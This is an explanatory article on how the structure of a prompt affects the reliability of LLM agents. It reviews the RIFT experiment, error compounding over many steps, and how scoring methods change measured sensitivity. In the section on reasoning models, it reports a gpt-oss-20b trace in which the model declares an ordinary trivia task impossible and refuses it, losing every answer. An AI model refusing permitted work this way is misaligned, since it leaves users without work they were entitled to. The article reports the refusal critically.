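# Sensitivity to prompt structure and the reliability of LLM agents and workflows

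## Prompt structure, agentic workflows and why sensitivity could matter

A large language model (LLM) takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and replies with more text. Small changes to the prompt can change the reply a lot. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) applies the term especially to changes that look minor or irrelevant. In a chat window this is mostly a nuisance. It could be more serious in the systems that companies now build on these models, where a model looks up records, calls other software and follows a written procedure with many steps. Someone has to write those steps down in order, and if a model follows them well in one layout and badly in another, editing the layout can break the system even if the rules stay the same.

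### One refund policy, written three ways

Take an online shop that hands its refund requests to a model. The shop could write its policy like this:

1. Look up the order. Note the price and the purchase date.
2. If the purchase is more than 30 days old, refuse the refund and stop.
3. Ask whether the item arrived damaged. If it did, the refund is the full price from step 1; if not, it is that price less $10.
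4. If the refund is above $200, ask a manager to approve it. If the manager declines, refuse the refund and stop.
5. Pay the refund.

This is a linear prompt: the model should carry out the steps in the order in which they stand. Step 3 contains a branch and also reaches back to step 1 for the price. A jumping prompt has the same steps but tells the model to take them in a different order from the written one:

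1. Look up the order. Note the price and the purchase date. Go to step 4.
2. Pay the refund. You are finished.
3. If the refund is above $200, ask a manager to approve it. If the manager declines, refuse the refund and stop. Otherwise go to step 2.
4. If the purchase is more than 30 days old, refuse the refund and stop. Otherwise go to step 5.
5. Ask whether the item arrived damaged. If it did, the refund is the full price from step 1; if not, it is that price less $10. Go to step 3.

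Anyone who follows the pointers goes 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 and does exactly what the linear version asks. Anyone who slips back into reading down the page pays the customer at the second line, before checking the date. (A fair comparison puts pointers in the linear prompt too, each leading to the next number, so that the two versions differ only in where the pointers lead.)

The shop could also write the policy as a program:

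```
def handle_refund(order_id, conversation):
    order = look_up(order_id)
    if order.age_in_days > 30:
        return refuse(conversation)
    damaged = ask_model("Did the item arrive damaged?", conversation)
    refund = order.price if damaged else order.price - 10
    if refund > 200 and not manager_approves(refund):
        return refuse(conversation)
    return pay(order_id, refund)
```

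Control flow is the set of rules that decide which step comes next, including branches, loops and stopping. In both prompts, the model has to work out the control flow from the text. In the program, the code specifies the control flow, and the model answers only one question, about the damage. The model can still get that answer wrong, but it cannot pay before the date check.

### What counts as structural sensitivity

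The three versions differ in layout but describe the same procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) represents a procedure as a directed graph, F = (N, E, n₀, T, D). N is the set of steps, and E is the set of arrows between them, some of which have conditions. The procedure starts at n₀ and can end at any member of T. D is the set of decision hubs, which are steps with more than one arrow leading out. In all three versions, the refund graph starts at the order lookup, ends in payment or refusal, and has decision hubs at the date check and the manager's approval.

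Prompt topology is a name for the layout: the order in which a prompt lays out its items, and the path it tells the model to take through them. The phrase comes from Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*. Structural sensitivity is a change in a model's behaviour when the arrangement or order of a prompt changes but its content does not. (The word "topology" has another use nearby. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) applies it to the order in which several agents take their turns, which is a property of a group of agents and not of a prompt.)

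Many edits don't change the topology. If the shop changes "refuse the refund" to "turn the request down" and the model behaves differently, that is paraphrase sensitivity, a response to new wording with the same meaning. Formatting sensitivity is a response to how the text looks, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives separators, capital letters and spacing as typical cases. A prompt can have all of these problems at once, and they are easy to confuse in a careless experiment because moving a step often means rewording it.

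The same prompt can also produce different replies on different runs, because a model usually samples its output from a probability distribution. To establish sensitivity, an experimenter therefore has to run each version of the prompt several times and check whether replies differ more between versions than between runs of the same version. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a paper on using LLMs to prioritise genes, distinguishes this randomness from sensitivity to the prompt: two similar prompts can each give nearly the same answer on every run but differ from each other, so low randomness does not prove low sensitivity.

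The order of instructions should sometimes affect what a model does. Suppose a policy says "no refunds after 30 days" and later says "members may return items for 60 days", without specifying which line wins. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, reports that among conflicting instructions of equal authority, explicit ones beat implicit ones, and after that later ones beat earlier ones. Under that convention, swapping the two lines ought to change the model's behaviour. Structural sensitivity is a defect only when the rearrangement leaves the correct behaviour the same, as it does in the two refund prompts above.

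### Where the control flow sits

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to that feedback. An LLM becomes an agent through a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks state. Tools are other programs, such as the shop's order database or its payment system. For each tool, the harness gives the model a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, parameters and output. An agentic workflow is a task done in several steps, at least some of them by a language model that may call tools. The sequence of actions in one run is called the trajectory. For a successful refund on a cheap item, the trajectory would be to look up the order, check the date, ask about damage and pay.

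Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a system in which models and tools run along predefined code paths. It uses "agent" to mean a system in which the model directs its own process. This distinction matters a lot for structural sensitivity.

At one extreme, the developer puts the whole refund policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any customer's message, and the model selects the tools, decides the order of steps, chooses how to repair a failed step and decides when to stop. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) defines LLM-controlled orchestration in roughly this way. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) objects to this approach in principle. It argues that asking a model what to do next means sampling a transition in the workflow graph from a probability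 distribution, when ordinary code can handle branching, looping and stopping exactly.

At the other extreme, an orchestrator, which is ordinary program code, keeps track of the current step and calls the model for each one. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) describe a version in which a server releases each instruction only after the model has reported a result for the previous one. They call this enforced decomposition. Decomposition is only advisory when the model has the list of steps but controls the sequence itself. They acknowledge that a model given only the current step cannot look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure itself.

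Many designs fall in between. Dennis and colleagues built an orchestrated system for comparison in which code tracks the current node, but a separate model call picks the branch at every decision hub. A system with an orchestrator can therefore still leave part of the control flow to the model. Dennis and colleagues also argue that frontier models, the most capable ones available, no longer need an orchestrator for conversations that follow a set procedure.

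The kind of structural sensitivity that matters for the jumping refund prompt is mainly a risk in the first arrangement. If the model is instead given one step at a time, the layout of the other four cannot cause errors.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a workflow has N steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets every step right is then p^N. At 99% per step, a model completes 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps without an error about 36% of the time. To complete 50 steps without an error 90% of the time, it would need about 99.8% per step.

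Even a slight sensitivity to layout could hurt a workflow with many steps. If a rearranged prompt lowers accuracy from 99% to 97% per step, the chance of completing the five-step refund without an error falls from about 95% to about 86%. For a 50-step procedure, it falls from about 60% to about 22%. A test of single steps on a few hundred examples could easily miss a two-point drop.

The p^N estimate depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent, which is usually false. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat p^N only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it. For example, with 20 steps and an average per-step accuracy of 95%, the formula predicts that 36% of runs will have no errors. With the same average, the true figure would be 0% if every run contained exactly one wrong step,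 and 95% if all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs.

Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistake can make every later result wrong. If the model notes the price as $90 when the customer paid $190, it can carry out steps 3 to 5 correctly and still pay the wrong amount. In a jumping prompt, a model that loses its place may answer every later instruction in the wrong position. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a subtler cause called self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes remain in the text the model works from and make further mistakes more likely.

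Checks and retries have the opposite effect. A tool can reject a malformed request, the model can look up the order again, and a manager can notice an odd sum. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three states: clean, contaminated (an error is present but has not yet caused failure) and failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. They use illustrative values of 3% for q and 5% for b. With no recovery, about one run in ten avoids failure for 100 steps. With r at 25%, about six in ten do. Halving q instead, with no recovery, would raise the figure only to about three in ten, so in this toy model, at least, catching errors helps more than making fewer of them.

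The answer also depends on what counts as success. Under the formula, a run succeeds only if every step is right. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software calls, grades a chain on the final answer and state, plus the earlier checks that later steps depend on, so a run can pass despite a harmless slip. The chance of completing a twenty-step task can therefore be higher than the 36% chance of getting every step right.

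### The argument from sensitivity to unreliability

The worry about deployed systems can now go into four steps:

1. A model's behaviour depends on how a prompt arranges a procedure, as well as on what the procedure says.
2. Real workflows vary in how they arrange their procedures.
3. The errors that result go uncaught.
4. Therefore deployed workflows of this kind are unreliable.

Jaffe and colleagues draw a conclusion of this sort when they extend their findings to workflow automation and multi-agent systems.

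Laboratory experiments can test the first premise more directly than the others, by keeping the content fixed and rearranging it. But "depends" is too weak to support the conclusion, which also requires knowing how large the effect is, in which models, and for which rearrangements. A model that easily handles the five-line jumping prompt might fail on a scrambled list of hundreds of questions.

Premise 2 looks plausible because policy documents change as they grow. If someone adds "before paying, see the exception in section 2" at the bottom, a linear prompt now contains a jump. Tool schemas also change when a supplier renames a parameter or a developer lists the tools in another order. How common branching procedures are in practice, and how many of them leave the control flow to the model, are separate empirical questions. A company that runs its policy as code has little exposure to this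 kind of sensitivity.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between a fault, which is a candidate cause; an error, which is a deviation in the system's state; and a failure, which is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. If a confusing layout leads an agent to skip a date check and pay somebody who bought the item last year, the layout is the fault, the skipped check is the error, and the payment is the failure. A check between the error and the payment could have prevented the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that reliability depends less on a lower error rate than on catching the first error before it compounds, though it describes its own evidence on recovery as only directional.

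Some errors don't show up in the result. If the model skips the date check and the customer happens to be within the 30 days, the payment is correct even though the model didn't follow the procedure. Schabert and Peters use the term "ungrounded" for correct answers produced without carrying out the procedure. A check on outcomes alone will pass them. The check itself may also be wrong, since developers and researchers often rely on an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct.

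The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same system. Studies might show that small models lose their place in prompts that jump around, that large companies have tangled procedures, and that some agents fail to notice their mistakes. That evidence would give the conclusion little support if the companies with tangled procedures used stronger models under an orchestrator, with a check before every payment. Whether a system is unreliable also depends on what error rate is acceptable for its task. A shop may tolerate one wrong refund in a hundred, but a hospital could not accept the same error rate for drug orders.

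### In what sense this is an alignment question

Alignment, in AI safety, concerns whether a system does what the people responsible for it intend. The best-known worries are about models with harmful goals, but a model can fail in the refund case without having one. If it pays at line 2 of the jumping prompt, it has lost its place in the instructions. Such errors matter for alignment because they affect how much authority people have over the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its models should follow a chain of command, which includes applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise says that the model should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on the model) and users. If a model's compliance with an operator's rule depends on where the rule appears in the prompt, the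 operator has less control than the chain of command suggests.

This point applies most strongly to the most important rules. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but grants that clear rules and decision procedures make the most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. An operator who writes "never pay more than $200 without approval" gives up some flexibility for predictability. If the model follows that line at the top of the prompt but not in the middle, the operator has lost flexibility without gaining predictability. Safety testing has the same weakness. A test places an instruction at one point in one prompt, and a pass is evidence about that layout. An operator who later pastes the same instruction into the fortieth paragraph of a longer document is relying on a rule that nobody has tested there.

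## The RIFT experiment: the same questions in a different order

The main experiment on prompt topology is RIFT (Reordered Instruction Following Testbed). Jaffe and colleagues at Emory University built it to vary the order in which a model has to work through a prompt while keeping the prompt's content fixed. Each prompt is a numbered list of trivia questions, and each question is followed by an arrow to the one the model should answer next.

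### Questions, arrows and jumps

The questions come from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants get a clue and have to phrase their reply as a question. Jaffe and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each clue as an ordinary question with a short answer. They removed question-answer pairs with superscripts, subscripts or unusual characters, and those with a comma in the answer, since the models would later have to separate their answers with commas. The dataset has 83,453 pairs in 24,907 categories.

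Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the baseline condition, it got one question at a time. In the linear condition, it got a numbered list of 10 to 300 questions (155 on average), and the arrow after each question pointed to the next number. The jumping condition used the same lists but changed where the arrows pointed. In both list conditions, the model had to output only its answers, separated by commas, in the order set by the arrows. The team ran 10,000 linear and 10,000 jumping prompts.

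An LLM judge compared each answer with the one expected at that position in the list, and could accept "an apple" for "apple". If an answer was wrong, the judge also recorded whether it would have been right for another question in the same prompt. Jaffe and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.

Each prompt is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of questions and E is the set of arrows between them. In a linear prompt, question i leads to question i + 1. In a jumping prompt, it leads to question (i + k) mod n, where n is the number of questions and k is a fixed jump distance. "Mod n" means that the count wraps round to the start of the list when it passes n. Jaffe and colleagues also require gcd(n, k) = 1, meaning that n and k share no factor larger than 1. This ensures that the path visits every question exactly once. With six questions and k = 2,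 for example, the path would run 1, 3, 5 and back to 1, and never reach the even-numbered questions.

Take n = 5 and k = 2. The prompt then has this form:

1. (Question) → Now answer question 3
2. (Question) → Now answer question 4
3. (Question) → Now answer question 5
4. (Question) → You are done
5. (Question) → Now answer question 2

The correct path is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Suppose two models can answer every question correctly, but one ignores the arrows and answers the questions from top to bottom, while the other misreads the first arrow, goes to question 5, and follows every arrow after that.

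| Position in the output | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question whose answer belongs there | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | |
| Model that ignores the arrows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Model that misreads one arrow | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | none | 1 of 5 |

The two models get the same score, although the second followed all but one of its arrows. In general, a model that knows every answer but ignores the arrows gets gcd(n, k − 1) of n questions right. For 155 questions and k = 2, that is one question, or about 0.65%.

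### The results

Jaffe and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and four are Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 and both gpt-oss models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The "Instruct" versions answer directly. All figures are percentages.

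| Model | Single question, mean | Linear, mean | Linear, median | Jumping, mean | Jumping, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.26 | 17.75 | 0 | 4.94 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.83 | 55.14 | 76.34 | 13.9 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.07 | 34.35 | 24.23 | 8.29 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.71 | 27.21 | 14.11 | 1.76 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.48 | 51.91 | 68.57 | 9.25 | 2.59 |
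| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 75.30 | 40.00 | 31.15 | 2.43 | 1.02 |

Every model does far worse on jumping prompts than on linear ones. The standard errors of the means are all below 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the gaps.

In the abstract, Jaffe and colleagues report that accuracy fell by "up to 72%" from the baseline. That figure is the drop in percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which went from 75.30% to 2.43%. In relative terms, this model lost 97% of its accuracy, and even gpt-oss-120b, which did best, lost 84%. The body of the paper also confuses percentage points with relative loss. The researchers define the drop from linear to jumping as a fraction of the linear score, but then report that it exceeds 12 percentage points for all models. Twelve points is the smallest difference from simply subtracting the scores (17.75 minus 4.94). Applying their formula to their table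 gives drops of 72% to 94%.

So the headline number undersells the collapse. It also measures the wrong thing, because it starts from the single-question score, and most of what separates a single question from a list of 155 has nothing to do with order. Splitting the fall into two steps makes this clearer:

| Model | Points lost, single question to linear | Points lost, linear to jumping | Share of linear score left under jumping |
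|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.51 | 12.81 | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.69 | 41.24 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 32.72 | 26.06 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 28.50 | 25.45 | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 28.57 | 42.66 | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 35.30 | 37.57 | 6% |

The three smallest models lose more points going from single questions to a linear list than going from a linear list to a jumping one. The first change keeps the questions in order but adds many more of them, requires a bare list of answers, and counts each answer only if it is in the right position. Only the drop from linear to jumping, which is between 13 and 43 points, measures structural sensitivity.

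Five of the models keep their relative order between single questions and linear lists, but gpt-oss-20b falls from fourth place to last, although Jaffe and colleagues describe linear accuracy as stable enough to preserve the ranking. The median linear score for gpt-oss-20b is 0, so it got nothing right on at least half of the lists that ran from top to bottom. The median for gpt-oss-120b is 76%, well above its mean of 55%. Its typical linear run came fairly close to its single-question accuracy, but a minority of very poor runs lowered the mean.

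In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) also found that length alone greatly reduces accuracy. They gave models two input numbers and a step-by-step arithmetic procedure, in which some steps used earlier results, and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. The failures included missing answers, premature answers and skipped steps. Jaffe and colleagues saw much the same failures on their longer lists.

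### Where the errors come from

Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers in RIFT were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. On linear prompts, these errors typically began when the model skipped a question, answered one twice or otherwise shifted its list of answers by one place. Later answers could then be factually right but marked wrong because they were out of position.

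This can lower scores severely on a long list. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and has a 1% chance of slipping at each question, with every answer from the slip onwards in the wrong place. It would score about 76% on a linear list of 10 questions and about 40% on a list of 155, even though its knowledge and its chance of slipping at each question are the same on both. Slips of this kind could account for much of the gap between single questions and linear lists in RIFT, although the mixture of near-normal runs and zeros for gpt-oss-20b suggests that some runs failed outright.

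On jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions that a model answered. Accuracy also fell as prompts got longer, and most models were close to zero by about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy on linear prompts began to fall at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. These lengths are far below the advertised context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) of gpt-oss-120b, at 131,000 tokens, and Qwen3, at 262,000. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that the length at which models can reliably follow structured instructions is an order of magnitude below the advertised limit, and they call the gap a deployment risk.

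That conclusion confuses prompt length with the number of steps. In RIFT, a longer prompt always has more questions, so tokens and steps increase together. A refund policy might fill 5,000 tokens with definitions and examples and still have only five steps. RIFT has no prompts like that, so its token limits don't apply to them.

A related problem is that a low pooled average mostly reflects failures deep into very long lists. If the lengths were spread evenly between 10 and 300 questions, which would give the reported average of 155, fewer than 4% of the prompts would have 20 questions or fewer. A model that answered the first 20 questions on every path perfectly and then stopped would average only about 22%. But the median for gpt-oss-120b corresponds to four or five right answers on a prompt of average length, so its typical run went wrong well before step 20.

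### Reasoning models

Both sizes of Qwen3 come in reasoning and non-reasoning versions, so the effect of reasoning can be compared directly. On jumping prompts, reasoning raises the mean score from 1.76% to 8.29% for the 4B model and from 2.43% to 9.25% for the 30B model. The 4B reasoning model therefore scores well above the 30B non-reasoning model. Size makes much less difference than reasoning within Qwen3, although gpt-oss-120b scores nearly three times as high as gpt-oss-20b.

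According to Jaffe and colleagues, the non-reasoning models most often failed to follow the jumps at all. Their median scores of 0.66% and 1.02% are consistent with this, since they amount to one or two right answers out of 155, roughly what a model would get by ignoring every jump. For these models, the clustering of correct answers at the start also needs careful interpretation, because question 1 comes first in both the written order and the jumping path, so a model that never jumps still gets its first answer in the right place.

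Reasoning models put more effort into the task but failed in stranger ways. They returned to questions they had already answered, misread an arrow as pointing to the question that contained it, or concluded too early that they had finished. Jaffe and colleagues inspected the models' written reasoning and attributed these failures to the models losing track of where they were and where they had been. On longer versions of the task, some models returned incoherent text or nothing.

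The paper includes one such trace, from gpt-oss-20b. The model answers question 1, then question 80, then gets stuck on Edward Ellington's nickname in question 2 and John Birks Gillespie's in question 3. It decides that the task is impossible and outputs a refusal. A fixed jump distance cannot produce the sequence 1, 80, 2, 3. Going from 1 to 80 means that k is 79, so the question after 2 would be 81. If the model was trying to follow the path, it had drifted back to the written order by its fourth question. But the run ended because the model couldn't remember two nicknames, and by refusing, it lost every other answer on the list.

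### Objections to the measurement

Scoring by position is the most serious weakness. An answer in the wrong place is a real error if a task needs its answers in order, so the choice isn't silly. The trouble is that one score mixes three abilities: knowing the answers, following the arrows and keeping a long list aligned. As the five-question example shows, it cannot tell a model that misread a single arrow from one that ignored them all. The flag for misplaced answers helps only a little, because both models would trigger it. A better score would count the share of arrows that the model obeyed, whatever happened earlier. (How far the choice of scoring method can create apparent sensitivity is a wider dispute, which the next section takes up.)

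Computing such a score would require matching each answer to its question, which is hard because models had to print answers without question numbers. The missing numbers probably also made the task harder for the models. After printing "iris", for example, a model has to identify the question it just answered, find that question's arrow, read the number and locate the question with that number elsewhere in the list. If it could print "80: iris", its output would record its position. Losing the numbers matters less on a linear list, where the next question is right below the last one.

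The system prompt adds to the difficulty. It tells the model to act as a "program executor, not a commentator" and includes the instructions "Never analyze the task or comment on it" and "Do not second guess yourself". These lines would make sense as a way to get clean output for automatic grading, but they forbid a non-reasoning model from writing down the path first and ticking off the questions, as a person would with such a list. The reasoning models could still work through the list privately, which may be part of why they did better.

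Jaffe and colleagues have a reply to such objections. They argue that the failures reflect a breakdown in "procedural control" rather than a lack of knowledge, because the questions and output format were the same in the linear and jumping conditions. This largely succeeds as a defence of comparing the two conditions. With the same questions, instructions and scoring rule, the six models scored much lower when the arrows jumped, and the jumps caused the difference. This shows that the models are sensitive to prompt structure, whatever one thinks of the scoring.

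The reply is weaker on the size of the effect, because the same format can hurt only one of the two conditions. Bare answers are a mild handicap on a linear list and probably a severe one on a jumping list, so the gap might be much smaller with numbered answers. The two conditions also differ in more than order. A model can answer a linear prompt perfectly while ignoring the arrows, but on a jumping prompt it has to read every arrow and search the list for a number each time. RIFT can show that this combination is hard, but not which part makes it hard. The reply also doesn't apply to the single-question baseline, which has a different format and doesn't have the same scoring problem.

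Most of the limitations Jaffe and colleagues list concern scope. They had only two H100 and two H200 graphics processors, which restricted the number of models, the range of prompt lengths and the number of repeated trials. Their LLM judge may have made mistakes in borderline cases. They used only trivia questions and acknowledge that the effects may differ in mathematics, planning or tool use. The prompts contained no conditional loops or repetition that depends on an earlier result. They also note that no model answered all the single questions correctly, which caps the score on the lists.

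RIFT's lack of tools and branches matters most for agents. In the refund example, the model looks up an order and gets a price back from the database, which can help it keep track of where it is in the procedure. In RIFT, the model has to produce up to 300 answers in one reply, with no feedback between them. Real procedures are harder than RIFT in one respect, because their branches depend on what the model finds out, but easier in others. It's unclear whether they are harder overall.

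### Is it a fundamental limitation?

In their abstract, Jaffe and colleagues generalize well beyond the six models they tested. They write that current architectures "internalize instruction following as a sequential pattern rather than a reasoning skill" and call structural sensitivity a fundamental limitation of these architectures. This claim predates most of the data. Reicin (2025) had already called the sensitivity a fundamental limitation "in LLM alignment and reasoning" in a seminar abstract, *Evaluating Instruction Following In Multistep Prompt Structures*, based on a pilot with 600 evaluations of seven open models. The largest drop in the pilot was 83%.

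A limitation of the architecture should persist when only the training changes. In RIFT, the Thinking and Instruct versions of each Qwen3 model share an architecture and a size but differ in their training, and the Thinking versions score four to five times as high on jumping prompts. Their scores are still very low, as Jaffe and colleagues stress, but a weakness that training can reduce this much is at least partly a weakness of training. The reasoning models also keep 18% to 28% of their linear scores, while the non-reasoning models keep 6%, which contradicts Jaffe and colleagues' description of the collapse as proportionally consistent across training strategies.

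In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis from the same team, Reicin (2026) tested four families of prompts on the jumping task with up to 300 questions: the existing prompt, one that had the model plan first, one that supplied the path, and one that had the model generate the path itself. The structured prompts raised coverage (the share of required steps that the model attempted) from about 21% to about 90%, and accuracy from about 2% to about 22%.

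Changing the prompt eliminated most of the premature stopping, so the original wording had caused much of it. Yet accuracy stayed low even when models attempted nearly every question. Reicin concludes that failing to finish and failing to keep order are largely separate problems. He also found that paths the model generated worked about 17% better than paths an algorithm supplied in an identical format, which is surprising because the supplied paths are guaranteed to be correct. He suggests that how faithfully a model follows a path depends on what produced the path. If so, models struggle both to work out the next question and to stay on a path they are given.

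In the RIFT paper, Jaffe and colleagues propose deeper changes to the models. They list three:

- explicit state tracking, which would give the model a dedicated record of its current position and of the steps it has completed;
- graph-based attention, which would change how the model weighs different parts of a text, so that it could follow the links between items and rely less on how near they are;
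- training objectives that reward robustness to structure over the matching of sequential patterns.

RIFT tested none of these. It also does not show that a system needs them, since an orchestrator can track the state outside the model. The single-question condition is roughly like that arrangement, and the same six models scored between 56% and 85% in it.

### What is known about stronger models

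Jaffe and colleagues chose open models because they wanted to know the models' training and settings, avoid unannounced changes by a provider, and study the kind of model that companies run when cost or privacy rules out a paid service. These are good reasons to start with open models, but they don't support the further claim that a range from 4B to 120B parameters "ensures" that the vulnerabilities are fundamental. Results from six models in two families can't establish that far more capable models have the same vulnerabilities.

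Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of RIFT. Its code does not seem to be public, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on a closed model or a 2026 frontier model. Jaffe and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 26 January 2026 and marked it as submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for computational linguistics. No conference or journal appears to have accepted it yet.

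The closest results on stronger models come from different tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models got a dictionary giving a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of a set of five-letter words, then had to keep a running total of the values for a list of those words. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 exceeded 100. As in RIFT, the model has to look something up at an arbitrary place in the prompt at each step. The task is easier than RIFT in that the list gives the order of the steps, so the model never has to work out the next step from the last one. Still, none of these models is newer than 2025, and the best of them completed about a hundred times as many steps as the 20 or so at which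 models stopped answering correctly in RIFT.

The newest models have little trouble finding things in a long prompt. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test in which it must pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a text of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 73.8%. Finding question 80 in a list of 155 should be easy by comparison, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can do this 155 times in a row without losing its place.

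Graphwalks comes closer to that. It gives a model a large graph as text and asks for a breadth-first search, which means finding everything one link from a starting point, then everything two links away, and so on. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* leaderboard, which covers prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, lists scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. LLM Stats is a third-party tracker, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, strong models still make many mistakes but can follow links through prompts at least 25 times as long as the ones where RIFT's models collapsed.

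A 2026 frontier model would probably do far better on RIFT than gpt-oss-120b did, at least on lists of a few dozen questions, but this is only a guess based on the evidence above. Testing it would take little compute, since the original experiment used only about 198 hours of GPU time for all six models. The most useful version would let models number their answers. It would also count the arrows they followed and report results separately for lists of 5 to 20 steps, which are closer in length to the refund policy than a list of 155 trivia questions is.

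## The twelve-template study: how scoring changes measured sensitivity

RIFT's scoring gave the same mark to a model that misread one arrow and a model that ignored them all. Research on prompt sensitivity in general has a similar problem. When a harmless edit lowers a model's score, the model may be giving worse answers, or equally good answers in a form the grading doesn't recognize.

### Seventy-six points from formatting

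The best-known evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each task, they drew 10 formats at random and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread they report for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, was 76 points.

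In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. The task has four possible labels, so random guessing would get about 25%. A score of 4% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards wrong labels regardless of the passage's content, because poorer understanding alone should only lower accuracy towards 25%.

Measured sensitivity already depended heavily on the grading method in the study that made it famous, by Sclar and colleagues. They usually graded by probability ranking, which counts the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, whatever the model would actually have written. They also tried exact prefix matching, which requires the model's text to begin with the expected answer. A single small format change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under probability ranking and in 24% under prefix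 matching.

Another drawback of spread is that it can only grow as an experimenter tries more formats. When Sclar and colleagues tried 320 formats on LLaMA-2-70B, the median spread was 17 points and the maximum was 88.

### Twelve templates and two ways of grading

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that grading causes most of the reported sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The six benchmarks included ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems).

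The study used 12 templates with the same content for each benchmark. One multiple-choice template labels the options A to D and asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Another labels them 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".

They then graded the models in two ways. The first used the usual fixed rules, such as probability ranking for multiple-choice questions. On NarrativeQA, a reading comprehension test, the rule counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The second used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer.

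On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model, had a standard deviation across the 12 templates of 0.28 under the fixed rule and 0.005 under the judge. The models' ranking also varied less from template to template under the judge. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Among the four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

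An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the fixed rule can recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, the average correlation was 0.96 under both methods. The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of the model with the 76-point spread. The judge cut its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%, because the fixed rule had been marking many correct answers wrong.

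The results for rankings are weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models, which probably beat the open ones under almost any template. Choosing between similar models using one template is therefore still risky, even with a good judge.

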